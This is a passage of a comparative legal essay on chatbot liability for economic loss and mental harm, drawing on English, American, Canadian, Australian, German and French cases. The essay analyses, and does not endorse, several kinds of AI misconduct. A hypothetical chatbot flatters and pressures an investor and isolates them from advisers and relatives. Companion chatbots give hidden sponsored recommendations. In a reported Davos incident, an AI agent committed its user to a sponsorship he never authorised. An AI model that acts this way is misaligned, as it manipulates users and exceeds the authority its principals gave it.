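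Some of the investor's $30,000 may have gone to somebody else, such as a person who sold out of the fund at its peak, but that does not make the loss harmless. Theft is also a transfer, and we do not usually excuse it for that reason. Transfers through deception also use up resources, because people spend time and money attempting them and guarding against them. And if the fund spent the money on a factory that nobody needed, nobody gained a comparable amount. When a chatbot sends thousands of people into the same investment, more people may gain as others lose, but more money may also go to useless projects.

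None of these arguments is very strong against a claim by one identified private user. But when the audience is large, the concern about huge and unpredictable liability returns, as does the problem of people who lose money at second hand. Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. This would limit liability by what the model did rather than by how many people it talked to. The duty would cover a model that planned a fraud, but not one that merely made a mistake about a fund's fees.

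### Six ways to draw the line

American law starts from the rule, stated in section 1 of the *Restatement*'s volume on economic harm, that there is no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing economic loss. The main exception is for special relationships. California judges found one, for example, when a notary botched a will and the intended heir lost the inheritance, and when a contractor renovating a building delayed the opening of a tenant's restaurant. In both cases, the defendant's work was meant to benefit the person who lost money.

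After a gas leak in Los Angeles in 2015, residents moved away for months and local businesses lost their customers. The businesses wanted to sue on behalf of everyone trading within five miles of the leak. Justice Cuéllar, writing for a unanimous court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), rejected their claims for purely economic losses. He thought that claims based on "mere proximity to an industrial accident" would leave judges with "intractable line-drawing problems", and he noted that other states mostly agreed.

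The states still differ in ways that could matter to a chatbot user. Rhode Island does not apply the rule to ordinary consumers who deal with businesses. According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court, Rhode Island judges let some private land buyers sue an engineer who had wrongly reported that the land was suitable for a septic tank, but rejected a similar claim by a corporation. Florida judges require some link between the parties or an extraordinary circumstance. Commercial fishermen there could sue over pollution that killed marine life, because their licences gave them a special interest in the catch.

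English judges relaxed the rule and then tightened it again. In *Junior Books v Veitchi* (1983), the House of Lords allowed a factory owner to sue a subcontractor over a badly laid floor, although the two had no contract. Lord Fraser disliked drawing an arbitrary line just because there had to be one somewhere. But Estates Gazette's *D F Estates Ltd and others v Church Commissioners for England* reports a 1988 case in which the occupiers of a flat could not recover the cost of replacing defective plaster. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991), a council had negligently approved the foundations of a house, which then cracked. Its owner sold it for £35,000 less than it would have fetched in good condition, and the Lords held that this was pure economic loss. The defect had damaged only the house itself, so the owner had merely bought something worth less than he had paid.

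English judges therefore do not treat a loss as property damage just because a purchase turned out badly. The investor could not avoid the rule by arguing that the chatbot had damaged the investment.

Canadian judges sort claims for pure economic loss into categories, including careless advice, dangerous goods and losses from damage to someone else's property. Some cases are still hard to decide. In the 1970s, a federal judge denied compensation to railways after a ship hit a bridge that they used but did not own. In a similar case in 1992, however, the Supreme Court of Canada awarded compensation to a railway by four votes to three.

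The leading case is now *1688782 Ontario Inc. v Maple Leaf Foods* (2020). Maple Leaf recalled some of its cold meats after an outbreak of listeria, and the owners of Mr. Sub sandwich shops ran short for weeks. Their franchise agreements required them to use Maple Leaf's meat, but they had no contract with Maple Leaf. Five of the nine judges rejected their claim for lost profits and damaged reputation. They held that Maple Leaf had undertaken to protect the health of the people who ate the meat, not the profits of the restaurants that sold it. They also thought the owners could have protected themselves through the contracts they had made. The four dissenting judges thought the owners had little real chance to do so. Chatbot users presented with a page of standard terms similarly have little chance to negotiate protection for themselves.

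The ability to protect oneself matters even more in Australia. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. The Perre family farmed nearby, and their potatoes stayed healthy. But Western Australia banned potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of an outbreak, so the Perres lost a valuable market for five years. The High Court of Australia allowed their claim. The company knew about the ban and could have worked out who would suffer from it. The Perres were vulnerable, meaning they could not protect themselves, because they had no dealings with the company and no say in what their neighbour planted.

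Courts accepted a 20-kilometre limit in Australia but not a five-mile limit in California because only the Australian distance came from the law that caused the loss. A farm 21 kilometres away could still sell its potatoes in Western Australia, whereas a hairdresser just over five miles from the Californian leak might have lost as many customers as one just inside the line.

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code gives a claim for careless or intentional injury to life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right", but it does not list wealth as such. German judges have therefore reached much the same result as *Spartan Steel*. When a power cut stopped an incubator and ruined the eggs inside, the poultry farmer could recover because the eggs were property. Factories that merely stood idle after someone damaged a cable could not recover under this section. For a time they could sometimes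 rely on local building regulations, as laws meant to protect them, but the Federal Court of Justice ended that in 1976. Judges do treat an established business as "another right", but only against interference aimed at the business itself. For other financial losses, a claimant may need to rely on section 826, which requires intent.

Article 1240 of the French civil code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another person to compensate them, and article 1241 extends this to carelessness. The damage must be certain and a direct result of the fault, but it can be purely financial. In 1970, after a bulldozer broke a gas pipe, France's highest civil court allowed a factory to claim for lost production. The factory was in almost the same position as Spartan Steel was with its four later melts.

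In the table on the investor's case, we assume that the company was careless but not dishonest. We also leave out the exceptions for bad advice, which could change several of the answers.

| System | Can the investor recover the $30,000? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually not | No general duty; Rhode Island may be an exception |
| England | No | Nobody took on responsibility for the investor's money |
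| Canada | No | The loss fits no category apart from advice |
| Australia | Probably not | The investor could have asked someone else |
| Germany | No | Wealth is not on the list, and nobody intended harm |
| France | Possibly | No bar, but the loss must be direct |

In Australia, the answer depends on what the chatbot did. An adult can normally limit the risk by consulting a second adviser or investing less, whereas the Perres could not protect themselves from the loss caused by their neighbour's potatoes. But if the chatbot spent three weeks telling the investor not to trust advisers or discuss the plan with relatives, the company would have trouble arguing that the investor should have consulted them. I still doubt many Australian judges would accept the investor's argument unless they also saw the case as one about advice.

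In France, the loss is certain once the investor has sold at a loss or the fund has collapsed. A fall in price while the investor still holds the shares is less certain, because the price may recover. The company would argue that the investor's own decision caused the loss, and a judge could reduce the damages if the investor was careless too. French law also normally bars a claimant from suing in tort over the defendant's breach of a contract between them. If the chatbot's terms of service are a contract that covers the advice, the investor therefore has to sue for breach of contract. Damages for a careless breach normally cover only losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract.

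### People who pay for harm to someone else

The rule makes recovery much harder for people who bear the costs when someone else is manipulated than for the investor, who talked to the chatbot directly. School districts in California, Florida, Rhode Island and Washington faced this problem when they sued Meta, Snap, Google and the owner of TikTok. The four districts alleged that the companies had deliberately built addictive platforms, and that schools had to pay for counselling, extra supervision and signal-blocking sleeves for pupils' phones as a result.

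Judge Kuhl rejected all four of the school districts' complaints in June 2024. Three included negligence claims, and she found that most of the losses in them were purely economic and that the companies had no special relationship with the schools. The districts argued that the harm had occurred on school property, but Kuhl held that spending money on a site does not make the expense property damage. A few claims concerned physical damage, such as a bathroom sink that a pupil had apparently torn from the wall by jumping on it. Kuhl found that the companies could not have foreseen that a child's depression would lead to such damage. Some pupils had damaged schools in imitation of TikTok "challenge" videos, but a federal law, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

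The Los Angeles County Superior Court judge's main concern was where liability would end. If public schools could recover, she reasoned, so could private schools and colleges. Employers might claim for the working days that former teenage users missed, and public health services for the cost of treating them. The effects of addiction could last for years after the companies changed their platforms. The districts offered no convincing test to distinguish their claims from these.

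The districts also sued for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Public bodies and parents had brought similar claims against the e-cigarette company JUUL, which settled for more than $1.7 billion. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that Kuhl thought the districts' claim was unlikely to succeed, because they were neither addicted themselves nor physically injured by their pupils' addiction.

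The districts appealed. At a hearing in August 2026, the judges questioned whether social media companies could be made to cover such costs (Dinzeo, 2026, *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs*). In November they declined to revive the claims, agreeing with Kuhl that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

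Other districts have done better in federal court. In *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed only some of the claims by school districts and local governments. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reports that in February a federal judge refused to dismiss a rural Kentucky district's claims, which resembled those of more than 1,000 others. Meta settled with the Kentucky district in May, before what would have been the first trial. About 1,200 districts still had claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). Companies may therefore pay some schools without a court ruling that they must. Federal judges apply state law to these claims, so the November ruling should carry the most weight in cases under California law.

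If other courts follow Kuhl's reasoning, most people around a chatbot user will have no claim for their own costs, even if the company could easily have foreseen them. An employer could not recover the cost of replacing the deluded user. A university that pays for counselling after a chatbot has isolated some of its students could not recover that cost, and a parent could not recover the cost of paying the investor's rent. France is more open to such claims. In 1955 a court in Colmar allowed a football club to recover for the loss of a player who had died in a road accident, although French judges often reject such claims because the loss is too indirect or uncertain.

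Kuhl's ruling against the schools does not cover people who used the platforms themselves. In October 2023, before she rejected the schools' claims, she allowed individual users to proceed with personal injury claims over much the same conduct. The special relationships that California judges recognise arise mostly from transactions in which one side can be understood to have taken on a duty to protect the other's interests. The schools did not argue that they had such a relationship with the companies. A user who pays for a chatbot and asks it where to put $40,000 has a better argument that one exists.

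## Money lost by acting on what a chatbot says

Judges developed the main exception to the economic loss rule for people who ask someone a question and act on the answer. Under the tort of negligent misstatement, a person who carelessly gives false information or advice can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. American and Canadian lawyers usually call this tort negligent misrepresentation.

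### From a bank reference to a casino

The tort began with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client called Easipower could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, which sent back a favourable reference. Easipower then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. It had no contract with Heller and had paid it nothing. The Law Lords nevertheless accepted that careless words could make a speaker liable for purely financial loss, if the speaker had voluntarily taken on responsibility for them. Lord Devlin described the necessary relationship as "equivalent to contract", meaning that it would have been a contract if there had been payment.

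The agency still lost, because Heller had given the reference expressly "without responsibility", and a bank cannot take on responsibility while refusing it. Companies that put a warning next to every chatbot answer rely on much the same argument.

In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords confined liability for careless statements to those made to a known recipient, for a specific purpose that the speaker knew about. Caparo had started buying shares in a company called Fidelity when it read Fidelity's audited accounts, and it relied on them to buy the rest. It later sued the auditors for carelessness, arguing that they should have known a bidder would rely on the accounts, because Fidelity's falling share price had made it a takeover target. The claim failed because Parliament requires audits so that shareholders can exercise their rights at general meetings, not so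 that people can decide which shares to buy.

English judges apply this strictly. In *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), a London casino wanted a credit reference for a gambler and had an associated company request it so that his bank would not learn the purpose. The bank vouched for him up to £1.6 million, although he had no account there at the time. His cheques bounced and the casino lost £802,940. The bank had no reasonable basis for the reference, but the UK Supreme Court held that it owed the casino nothing because it had no reason to think anyone except the associated company would use it. A cousin who read the chat and copied the investor's trade would have no claim for the same reason.

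An English claimant therefore has to establish four things:

1. The defendant, or someone speaking for the defendant, carelessly made a false statement.
2. The defendant took on responsibility for it towards the claimant, knowing roughly who would use it and for what kind of transaction.
3. The claimant relied on it, and this was reasonable.
4. The loss came from the risk that the statement was meant to address.

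The last of these can greatly reduce a claim. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells the investor that a fund charges no entry fee, when the fee is 2%. The investor puts in $40,000 and loses $30,000 when the market falls. Even if the investor would have bought something else had they known about the fee, the bank would probably owe only $800, because the mistake concerned the fund's cost and not its risk of falling. If the chatbot had said that the fund guaranteed investors' capital, the bank could owe the whole $30,000.

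American law puts more weight on the speaker's business purpose. Section 5 of the *Restatement*'s volume on economic harm covers people who carelessly give others false information to guide them, either in the course of business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. They are liable to the person or limited group they mean to guide, for losses in the kind of transaction they mean to influence. The section excludes misstatements that one party to a contract makes to the other while negotiating or performing it, because contract law has its own remedies for those. A company whose terms of service bind the user can therefore argue that section 5 does not apply, although not every state limits liability in this way.

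A New York judge applied this kind of rule to a computer service in *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987). A subscriber read an online report about a Canadian oil company and invested. The report did not say that its prices were in Canadian dollars, and he lost money and sued. The judge dismissed the claim because the subscriber's relationship with the service was no closer than a newspaper reader's with the newspaper. A chatbot company could make the same comparison, although a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can advise each user individually on what to do with their savings.

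### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Wong writes in *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, that the only decision directly about a chatbot's careless statement seems to be *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page setting out that policy.

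Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a company serving a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also pointed to its contract terms but had not supplied a copy.

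Rivers awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 for the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees. The individual fares and taxes in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

The case is weak authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. Wong notes that Rivers cited no earlier case for the duty of care. The facts were also unusually favourable to Moffatt, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and described the airline's fares to a customer about to buy one. The decision is much less helpful to someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a fund that the chatbot's company does not run.

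Other rulings may take a while. Wong doubts that someone who received one bad answer from ChatGPT would think it worthwhile to sue OpenAI.

### When the words count as the company's

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce discussed the Canadian decision in its draft statement of January 2026, but thought an English court would need more analysis to reach the same result. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI*, the drafters thought a court more likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the outputs are predetermined, or if the company presents the chatbot as its authorised representative. A bot that picks from a list of approved answers is an easy case. A chatbot that composes its own answers may be more like someone who passes on information from another source, such as a travel agent, who does not necessarily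 vouch for a hotel's brochure by handing it to a customer.

Judges have also sometimes held people liable because they knew, or should have known, that a false statement was circulating. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, which may repeat the same mistake for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot had misled another passenger in March, that passenger would have had a stronger case than Moffatt.

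Even if a chatbot's statement counts as the company's own, a false answer does not prove carelessness. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce suggests looking for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than judging the output. A bank can easily test whether its chatbot describes a dozen savings products correctly. But nobody can test every question that people might ask a general-purpose chatbot, so its developer can argue more plausibly that it took reasonable care and the model still made a mistake.

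HSF Kramer reports that a company may owe a duty of care to a group, such as visitors to its website, without knowing who a particular visitor is or what the chatbot told that person. But for a developer to owe this duty, it will generally need to know that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose, which is harder to show for a general-purpose model.

It is debatable whether a company knows what is in its chat logs. In *Caparo*, Lord Oliver wanted an adviser to know the purpose of the advice, who would receive it, and that the recipient was likely to act on it without independent inquiry. Most of this is in the log of the investor's three weeks of conversation, which no employee has read. But Lord Oliver accepted that an adviser could know these things "inferentially", and a company that advertises help with financial planning can surely infer that some users will act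 on what they read. However, people also use the same chatbot to draft wedding speeches and learn about photosynthesis, and Lord Bridge refused to impose a duty towards strangers who might use a statement for any of a variety of purposes.

Wong would look at how the company markets the chatbot. If it sells an "intelligent assistant", the scope of its duty could include information and advice at the level of a human secretary. This may not help the investor much, since few people ask a secretary to choose their investments. Wong expects courts to avoid defining the scope solely by the company's contract and warnings, or by whatever the chatbot writes. The latter would be unfair to the company because some users deliberately trick chatbots into producing surprising answers.

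### Three versions of the investor's case

Suppose the investor uses a chatbot on a bank's website that says one of the bank's funds guarantees the $40,000. The fund has no guarantee, and the investor loses $30,000. In England and Canada, the investor's claim against the bank should succeed if the bank tested the chatbot carelessly. The bank offered the chatbot so that customers could ask about its products, and a customer deciding whether to buy one is the sort of person it had in mind. The bank might argue that the investor should have read the prospectus. This argument is somewhat stronger than Air Canada's, because people have more reason to check the documents before committing all their savings than before booking a flight.

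In the United States, the exclusion in section 5 might leave the investor to rely on contract law, which often lets a buyer cancel a purchase that the seller induced by an important false statement. Australian judges follow *Hedley Byrne*, and in *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council* (1981) they held a council liable to land buyers after it answered an enquiry without mentioning its road-widening plans. German judges often find an unspoken contract between a bank and its customer to give information if the answer is clearly important to the customer and the bank has special expertise or its own financial interest. The bank then has to pay for careless mistakes that cause only financial loss. French claimants do not need an exception for advice, because the general rule already covers financial loss.

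Suppose that a general-purpose chatbot, run by a company unconnected to the bank, says the same thing about the same fund beneath a warning that it makes mistakes. In England, the investor's lawsuit against that company would probably fail even without the warning, because the company did not take on responsibility for the investor's decision about the fund. The warning weakens the case further, because it suggests that the company does not vouch for the answer and gives the investor a reason to check it.

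English judges have taken warnings on websites seriously. In *Patchett v Swimming Pool and Allied Trades Association* (2009), a couple chose a pool installer after reading on a trade association's website that it vetted its members. The installer was not a full member and became insolvent before finishing the pool. The Court of Appeal rejected the couple's claim against the association by two votes to one, largely because the website encouraged customers to ask for an information pack and the couple had not.

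But a notice under every answer is less useful than that website's advice, because it does not identify which answer is wrong or where to find the right one. A company that charges for answers also wants its customers to rely on at least some of them. Wong points out that it would be odd if a person who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee could use a general disclaimer to reduce the scope of their duty to nothing. The investor's argument would be much stronger if the company sold a special service for choosing investments, or if the investor had asked for confirmation and the chatbot had replied that it had checked the prospectus.

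According to HSF Kramer, a court may consider how the company marketed the tool, whether it was for consumers or professionals, and what people generally expect of such models. It may also consider the prompts, since an investor who asked the chatbot to make the best possible case for the fund would have little basis for complaining that the answer was one-sided. If the investor established a duty but had also been careless, a judge could reduce the damages, although Enyo Law reports that the taskforce thinks this is less likely for non-commercial users than for commercial ones.

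In the last version, everything the chatbot says about the fund is true. The fund returned 19% last year, the offer closes on Friday, and the chatbot describes the risks in full. But for three weeks it praises the investor's instincts, and it mentions the Friday deadline again whenever the investor expresses a doubt. The investor buys on Thursday night and loses $30,000.

An actionable misrepresentation needs a false statement, as Mary Young explains in the *New Law Journal*. The investor's claim therefore fails before the judge has to decide who was responsible for the chatbot or whether the investor's reliance was reasonable. A half-truth can count as a false statement, but the chatbot hid nothing here. The investor would have a case if it had mentioned last year's gain and left out large losses in the two years before. The investor could argue that the praise was false, but judges tend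 to treat such praise as sales talk or opinion.

The investor might instead complain that the advice was bad. English judges have extended *Hedley Byrne* from statements to careless services, so a financial adviser who recommends putting all of a client's savings into one risky fund may be liable even if every fact in the recommendation is correct. But the company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has usually not undertaken to act as a financial adviser. Even a real adviser's duty mainly concerns whether the investment suits the client. An adviser who flatters a client into a suitable investment is not liable for the flattery if the investment falls in value, and recommending an unsuitable investment is just as negligent when done calmly, so the investor has to prove something other than the flattery and pressure to win on this basis.

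### Advertising in the conversation

A company that earns money from what its users buy has an incentive to build chatbots that recommend some products more warmly than others. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, is particularly worried about companion chatbots, whose users think they are talking to a friend, not a shop. Figueroa argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotional content in these conversations, including when users already pay for the chatbot. Figueroa considers such advertising a distinct form of economic harm. Each instance is likely to look trivial, but at scale the advertising moves a lot of money and corrupts the medium in which people talk.

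A claim for negligent misstatement would rarely help these users. Suppose a companion chatbot recommends a $60 kettle because the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. If the chatbot says it chose the kettle purely because it suits the user best, that statement is false. If it says only that the kettle boils quickly and looks nice, the statement may be true, and English law does not impose a general duty on sellers to volunteer information.

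A user who can identify a false statement must still prove a loss. In *Moffatt*, Rivers said that damages are generally the difference between the price paid and the market value. If a user pays $60 for a recommended kettle that sells for $60 everywhere, the difference is zero, even if the user would not otherwise have bought a kettle. If an equally good one costs $45, the user might argue for $15. Few people would sue over $15, but a million buyers who followed the same recommendation would lose $15 million in total. The real total depends on how often sponsored recommendations change what people buy and how much worse or more expensive the sponsored products are.

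This makes Figueroa's argument about scale persuasive, at least where people overpay. It is harder to claim damages for advertising that corrupts the conversation, because a user who learns that an advertiser paid for a trusted companion chatbot to mention kettles may feel betrayed without losing any money. A ban suits that complaint better than a claim for compensation, and consumer statutes already restrict some hidden advertising. The sums can also be large. Figueroa mentions a man who spent $10,000 on extras in a virtual-girlfriend app. If he knew the prices and got what he paid for, he would have the same difficulty as the investor to whom the chatbot told only the truth.

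### Agents that spend the user's money

Some AI agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, can spend money for their users. The user may then lose money without having believed anything false or decided to buy anything.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and promised that Heyneman would buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

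If a human assistant had done this, the answer under the law of agency would be fairly clear. An agent can bind the person they act for (the principal) if the principal authorised the deal or led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. Heyneman had authorised meetings, not a sponsorship. Unless he had given the businessman reason to think otherwise, he would owe nothing, and the businessman could claim against the assistant for pretending to have authority.

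The businessman cannot sue software. A judge may also decide that the software is not a legal agent and treat its messages as the user's own, like an order from an online shopping account. Under contract law, the user may then be bound by messages they never read if a reasonable recipient would have taken them as a genuine offer to sponsor an event. Nearly every American state has adopted a law that allows electronic agents to make contracts even if no human reviews the terms.

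The user could try to escape the deal by arguing that it was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell at around 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader sued. Most of the judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding. They looked at what the trader's programmer had known when writing the program, and found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. The absurd price alone did not release the counterparties, whose side of the trades was also automated. By the same reasoning, a user whose agent pays far too much to another company's agent may have to honour the deal, unless someone at the other company knew about the mistake or designed its agent to exploit such mistakes.

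The user could then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Yao thinks a broad instruction could be read as authorizing the agent to arrange a sponsorship or not, because a sponsorship is one way to get a speaking slot. To Yao, it matters whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user shared or something the agent chose and never presented to him. The log of the interaction should provide the evidence. Yao proposes requiring developers to build agents that check the user's limits, are open about what they do not know, and keep such logs.

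California's AB 316 bars a company from defending itself merely by saying that its AI system acted autonomously. The rule applies to people who used a system as well as to those who developed or modified it. The law does not create a new right to sue.

An agent's user has a better argument than the investor who asked a general-purpose chatbot about a fund. The agent's supplier agreed to carry out a task with the user's money, which makes it easier to find that it took on responsibility. Letting an agent promise $31,000 without first asking the user also looks careless. The user could also have a claim in contract, though the supplier's terms may limit what it owes. Meanwhile, the user has to deal with the seller and bears the loss unless the supplier pays.

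A supplier can avoid much of this risk by making the agent ask the user before each purchase. A user who approves a $31,000 sponsorship after reading an accurate summary has little ground for complaint. But if the summary said 2,400 francs instead of 24,000, the dispute is about a false statement the user relied on.

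## Psychiatric injury and the limits on claims for mental harm

The chatbot harmed the deluded user's mind before the user lost a job. Judges treat some mental harm as an injury, like a damaged lung, and leave people to bear the rest. Lawyers call the first kind psychiatric injury, or nervous shock in older cases.

To claim for mental harm, a person must have suffered serious enough harm and, in many cases, must also have had the right connection with the event that caused it. A mother who falls ill after a car kills her child may meet the first requirement but not the second, because she was at work when it happened.

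### Why judges limited these claims

In *Victorian Railways Commissioners v Coultas* (1888), a train narrowly missed a woman on a level crossing, and the fright made her ill. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, rejected her claim because nothing had struck her. English judges soon abandoned that rule. In 1901 they accepted that a barmaid could sue after someone drove a horse-drawn van into her pub and the shock brought on a premature birth. In 1925 they allowed a claim over the death of a woman who had feared for her children's safety, not her own. The UK Supreme Court's *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024) traces this history and notes that many early claimants had physical symptoms, such as damaged eyesight. The judges' concern was that the injury had come through the eyes or ears.

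Once judges accepted claims for psychiatric injury, they had to decide how far to extend liability. In *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1983), a woman learned at home that her family had been in a road accident two miles away. At the hospital she found that one daughter was dead, and saw her husband and other children in pain and still covered in oil and dirt. The House of Lords allowed her claim, but Lord Wilberforce set out four arguments against extending liability much further. There might be a flood of claims, some fraudulent. The burden on defendants might be out of proportion to their carelessness. Evidence would be harder to assess and trials would take longer. Any extension should be left to Parliament. Lord Steyn later added that the prospect of compensation might slow claimants' recovery, and that it is hard to distinguish acute grief from illness.

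The first and third of Wilberforce's arguments are weaker for chatbots than for road accidents. A log records every word of the conversation, so a judge knows much more about what the deluded user experienced than about what Mrs McLoughlin saw in the hospital. The concern about disproportionate liability is harder to dismiss, as it was for financial loss, and it is the only one of Lord Steyn's concerns that the majority in *Paul* gave significant weight.

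### How serious the harm must be

In *Hinz v Berry* (1970), a woman saw a car run into her family's picnic, killing her husband and injuring her children. Lord Denning said that English law awards nothing for grief or sorrow, but does compensate "any recognisable psychiatric illness". Judges have since required claimants to show such an illness.

The claimant must have had the illness, but nobody needs to have diagnosed it at the time. A psychiatrist can examine the claimant or review the records years later for the trial. This matters for deluded users, because people who are sure they have made a great discovery see no reason to consult a doctor.

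The psychiatrist might still find no illness. Clinically, a delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and the standard American manual requires delusions to last at least a month for a diagnosis of delusional disorder. A diagnosis is quite likely if the user still believed in the discovery after three physicists had explained the error. A user who gave up the belief after the first physicist's email may only have been badly misinformed. Only the first user would have suffered an injury in English law, even if both had resigned from the same job.

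Most Australian states have legislated a similar rule. Under the Civil Liability Act 2002 in New South Wales, a claimant with mental harm but no physical injury can recover damages, including for earnings lost because of that harm, only if they have a recognised psychiatric illness.

For mental harm claims, Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires a disturbance that amounts to illness. On 6 December 2022 it ruled on the claim of a father who had become ill after learning that his young daughter had been sexually abused. Previously, relatives in his position also had to show that they were worse affected than people normally are by such news. The court dropped that extra requirement, so a relative's illness now counts as an injury to health on the same terms as anyone else's, though ordinary distress still does not.

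The Supreme Court of Canada now considers how mental harm affects the claimant's life instead of requiring a diagnosis. In *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), a man developed a major depressive disorder after seeing a dead fly in an unopened bottle of drinking water. The court required mental harm to be "serious and prolonged", and his was, but he lost for another reason. In *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), the court decided that a claimant could meet this standard without proving a recognised psychiatric illness.

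According to Wagners' *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2018), Mohsen Saadati was in five road accidents between 2003 and 2009, and his case concerned the second, in which another driver hit his truck. The trial judge had no diagnosis but awarded him 100,000 Canadian dollars after friends and relatives described how his personality had changed. An appeal court overturned the award because there was no expert evidence of an illness, and the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously restored it. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness* explains that the harm must still exceed the "ordinary emotional disturbances" that everyone occasionally experiences. Judges consider how badly it impaired the claimant's thinking and daily activities, how long it lasted and whether treatment helped.

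The main argument for the Canadian test is consistency. Someone with an injured back does not have to prove that the condition has a name in a medical manual, and the judges saw no good reason to demand this only of people with mental injuries, according to the Law Times digest *No necessary relationship between reasonably foreseeable mental injury and diagnostic classification*. The argument against it is that a diagnosis comes from someone other than the claimant's friends and gives both parties a better idea of who will win before they spend money on a trial. Even critics of the English rule accept that there must be some minimum. The Canadian approach seems preferable for chatbot users because it can take account of a lost job and six months of sleeplessness, whether or not these fit a diagnosis that psychiatrists wrote before chatbots were common.

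American courts usually require serious or severe emotional harm. It need not be a recognised illness, although some courts also require physical symptoms. French judges compensate moral harm, a broad category that includes grief and anguish. In 1962 France's highest civil court allowed the owner of a racehorse to claim for sorrow at its death.

### How the claimant must stand to the accident

English judges divide claimants into primary victims, who were directly involved in an event, and secondary victims, who witnessed injury to someone else. *Page v Smith* (1995) shows how generous the rules for primary victims can be. A minor car crash left Mr Page physically unhurt but revived his chronic fatigue syndrome. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the other driver could be liable because he should have foreseen that a crash might injure Page physically. It did not matter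 whether anyone could have foreseen this illness in a person of ordinary resilience.

The rules for secondary victims come mainly from *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991), about the fatal crush at the Hillsborough football stadium. Ten people who had lost relatives appealed to the House of Lords, and all ten lost. A later Hillsborough case, *Frost* (1998), summarised what they would have needed:

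1. a close tie of love and affection with the victim
2. presence at the accident or its immediate aftermath
3. direct perception of it, as opposed to hearing about it from someone else

One of the ten was at the match and lost two brothers, but he had not proved that he was close to them. Others watched on television, which the judges did not accept as equivalent to being there. In *Frost* itself, police officers who had worked at the stadium argued that they were primary victims. The majority disagreed because the officers had not been in physical danger or believed that they were.

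*Paul* added that a secondary victim must have witnessed an accident, meaning an unexpected and unintended event that causes or threatens injury by violent external means. Two sisters, aged 9 and 12, were out shopping when their father collapsed from a heart attack and died. They alleged that a hospital had negligently failed to find his heart disease 14 months earlier. Six of the seven judges rejected their claim and two other claims about undiagnosed illness.

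The majority gave three main reasons for insisting on an accident. First, an accident happens at a particular time and place, so it is usually clear who was there. Second, seeing one happen to a relative is disturbing even if the relative escapes unhurt. Third, if a car swerves towards a mother and child crossing the road, the mother is afraid for both of them, and no court could separate the two fears. Lord Burrows dissented and, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, would have treated the death itself as the event and let all three claims proceed. The legal scholar Matthew Leitch also objects in *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the idea is less clear than the majority suggests.

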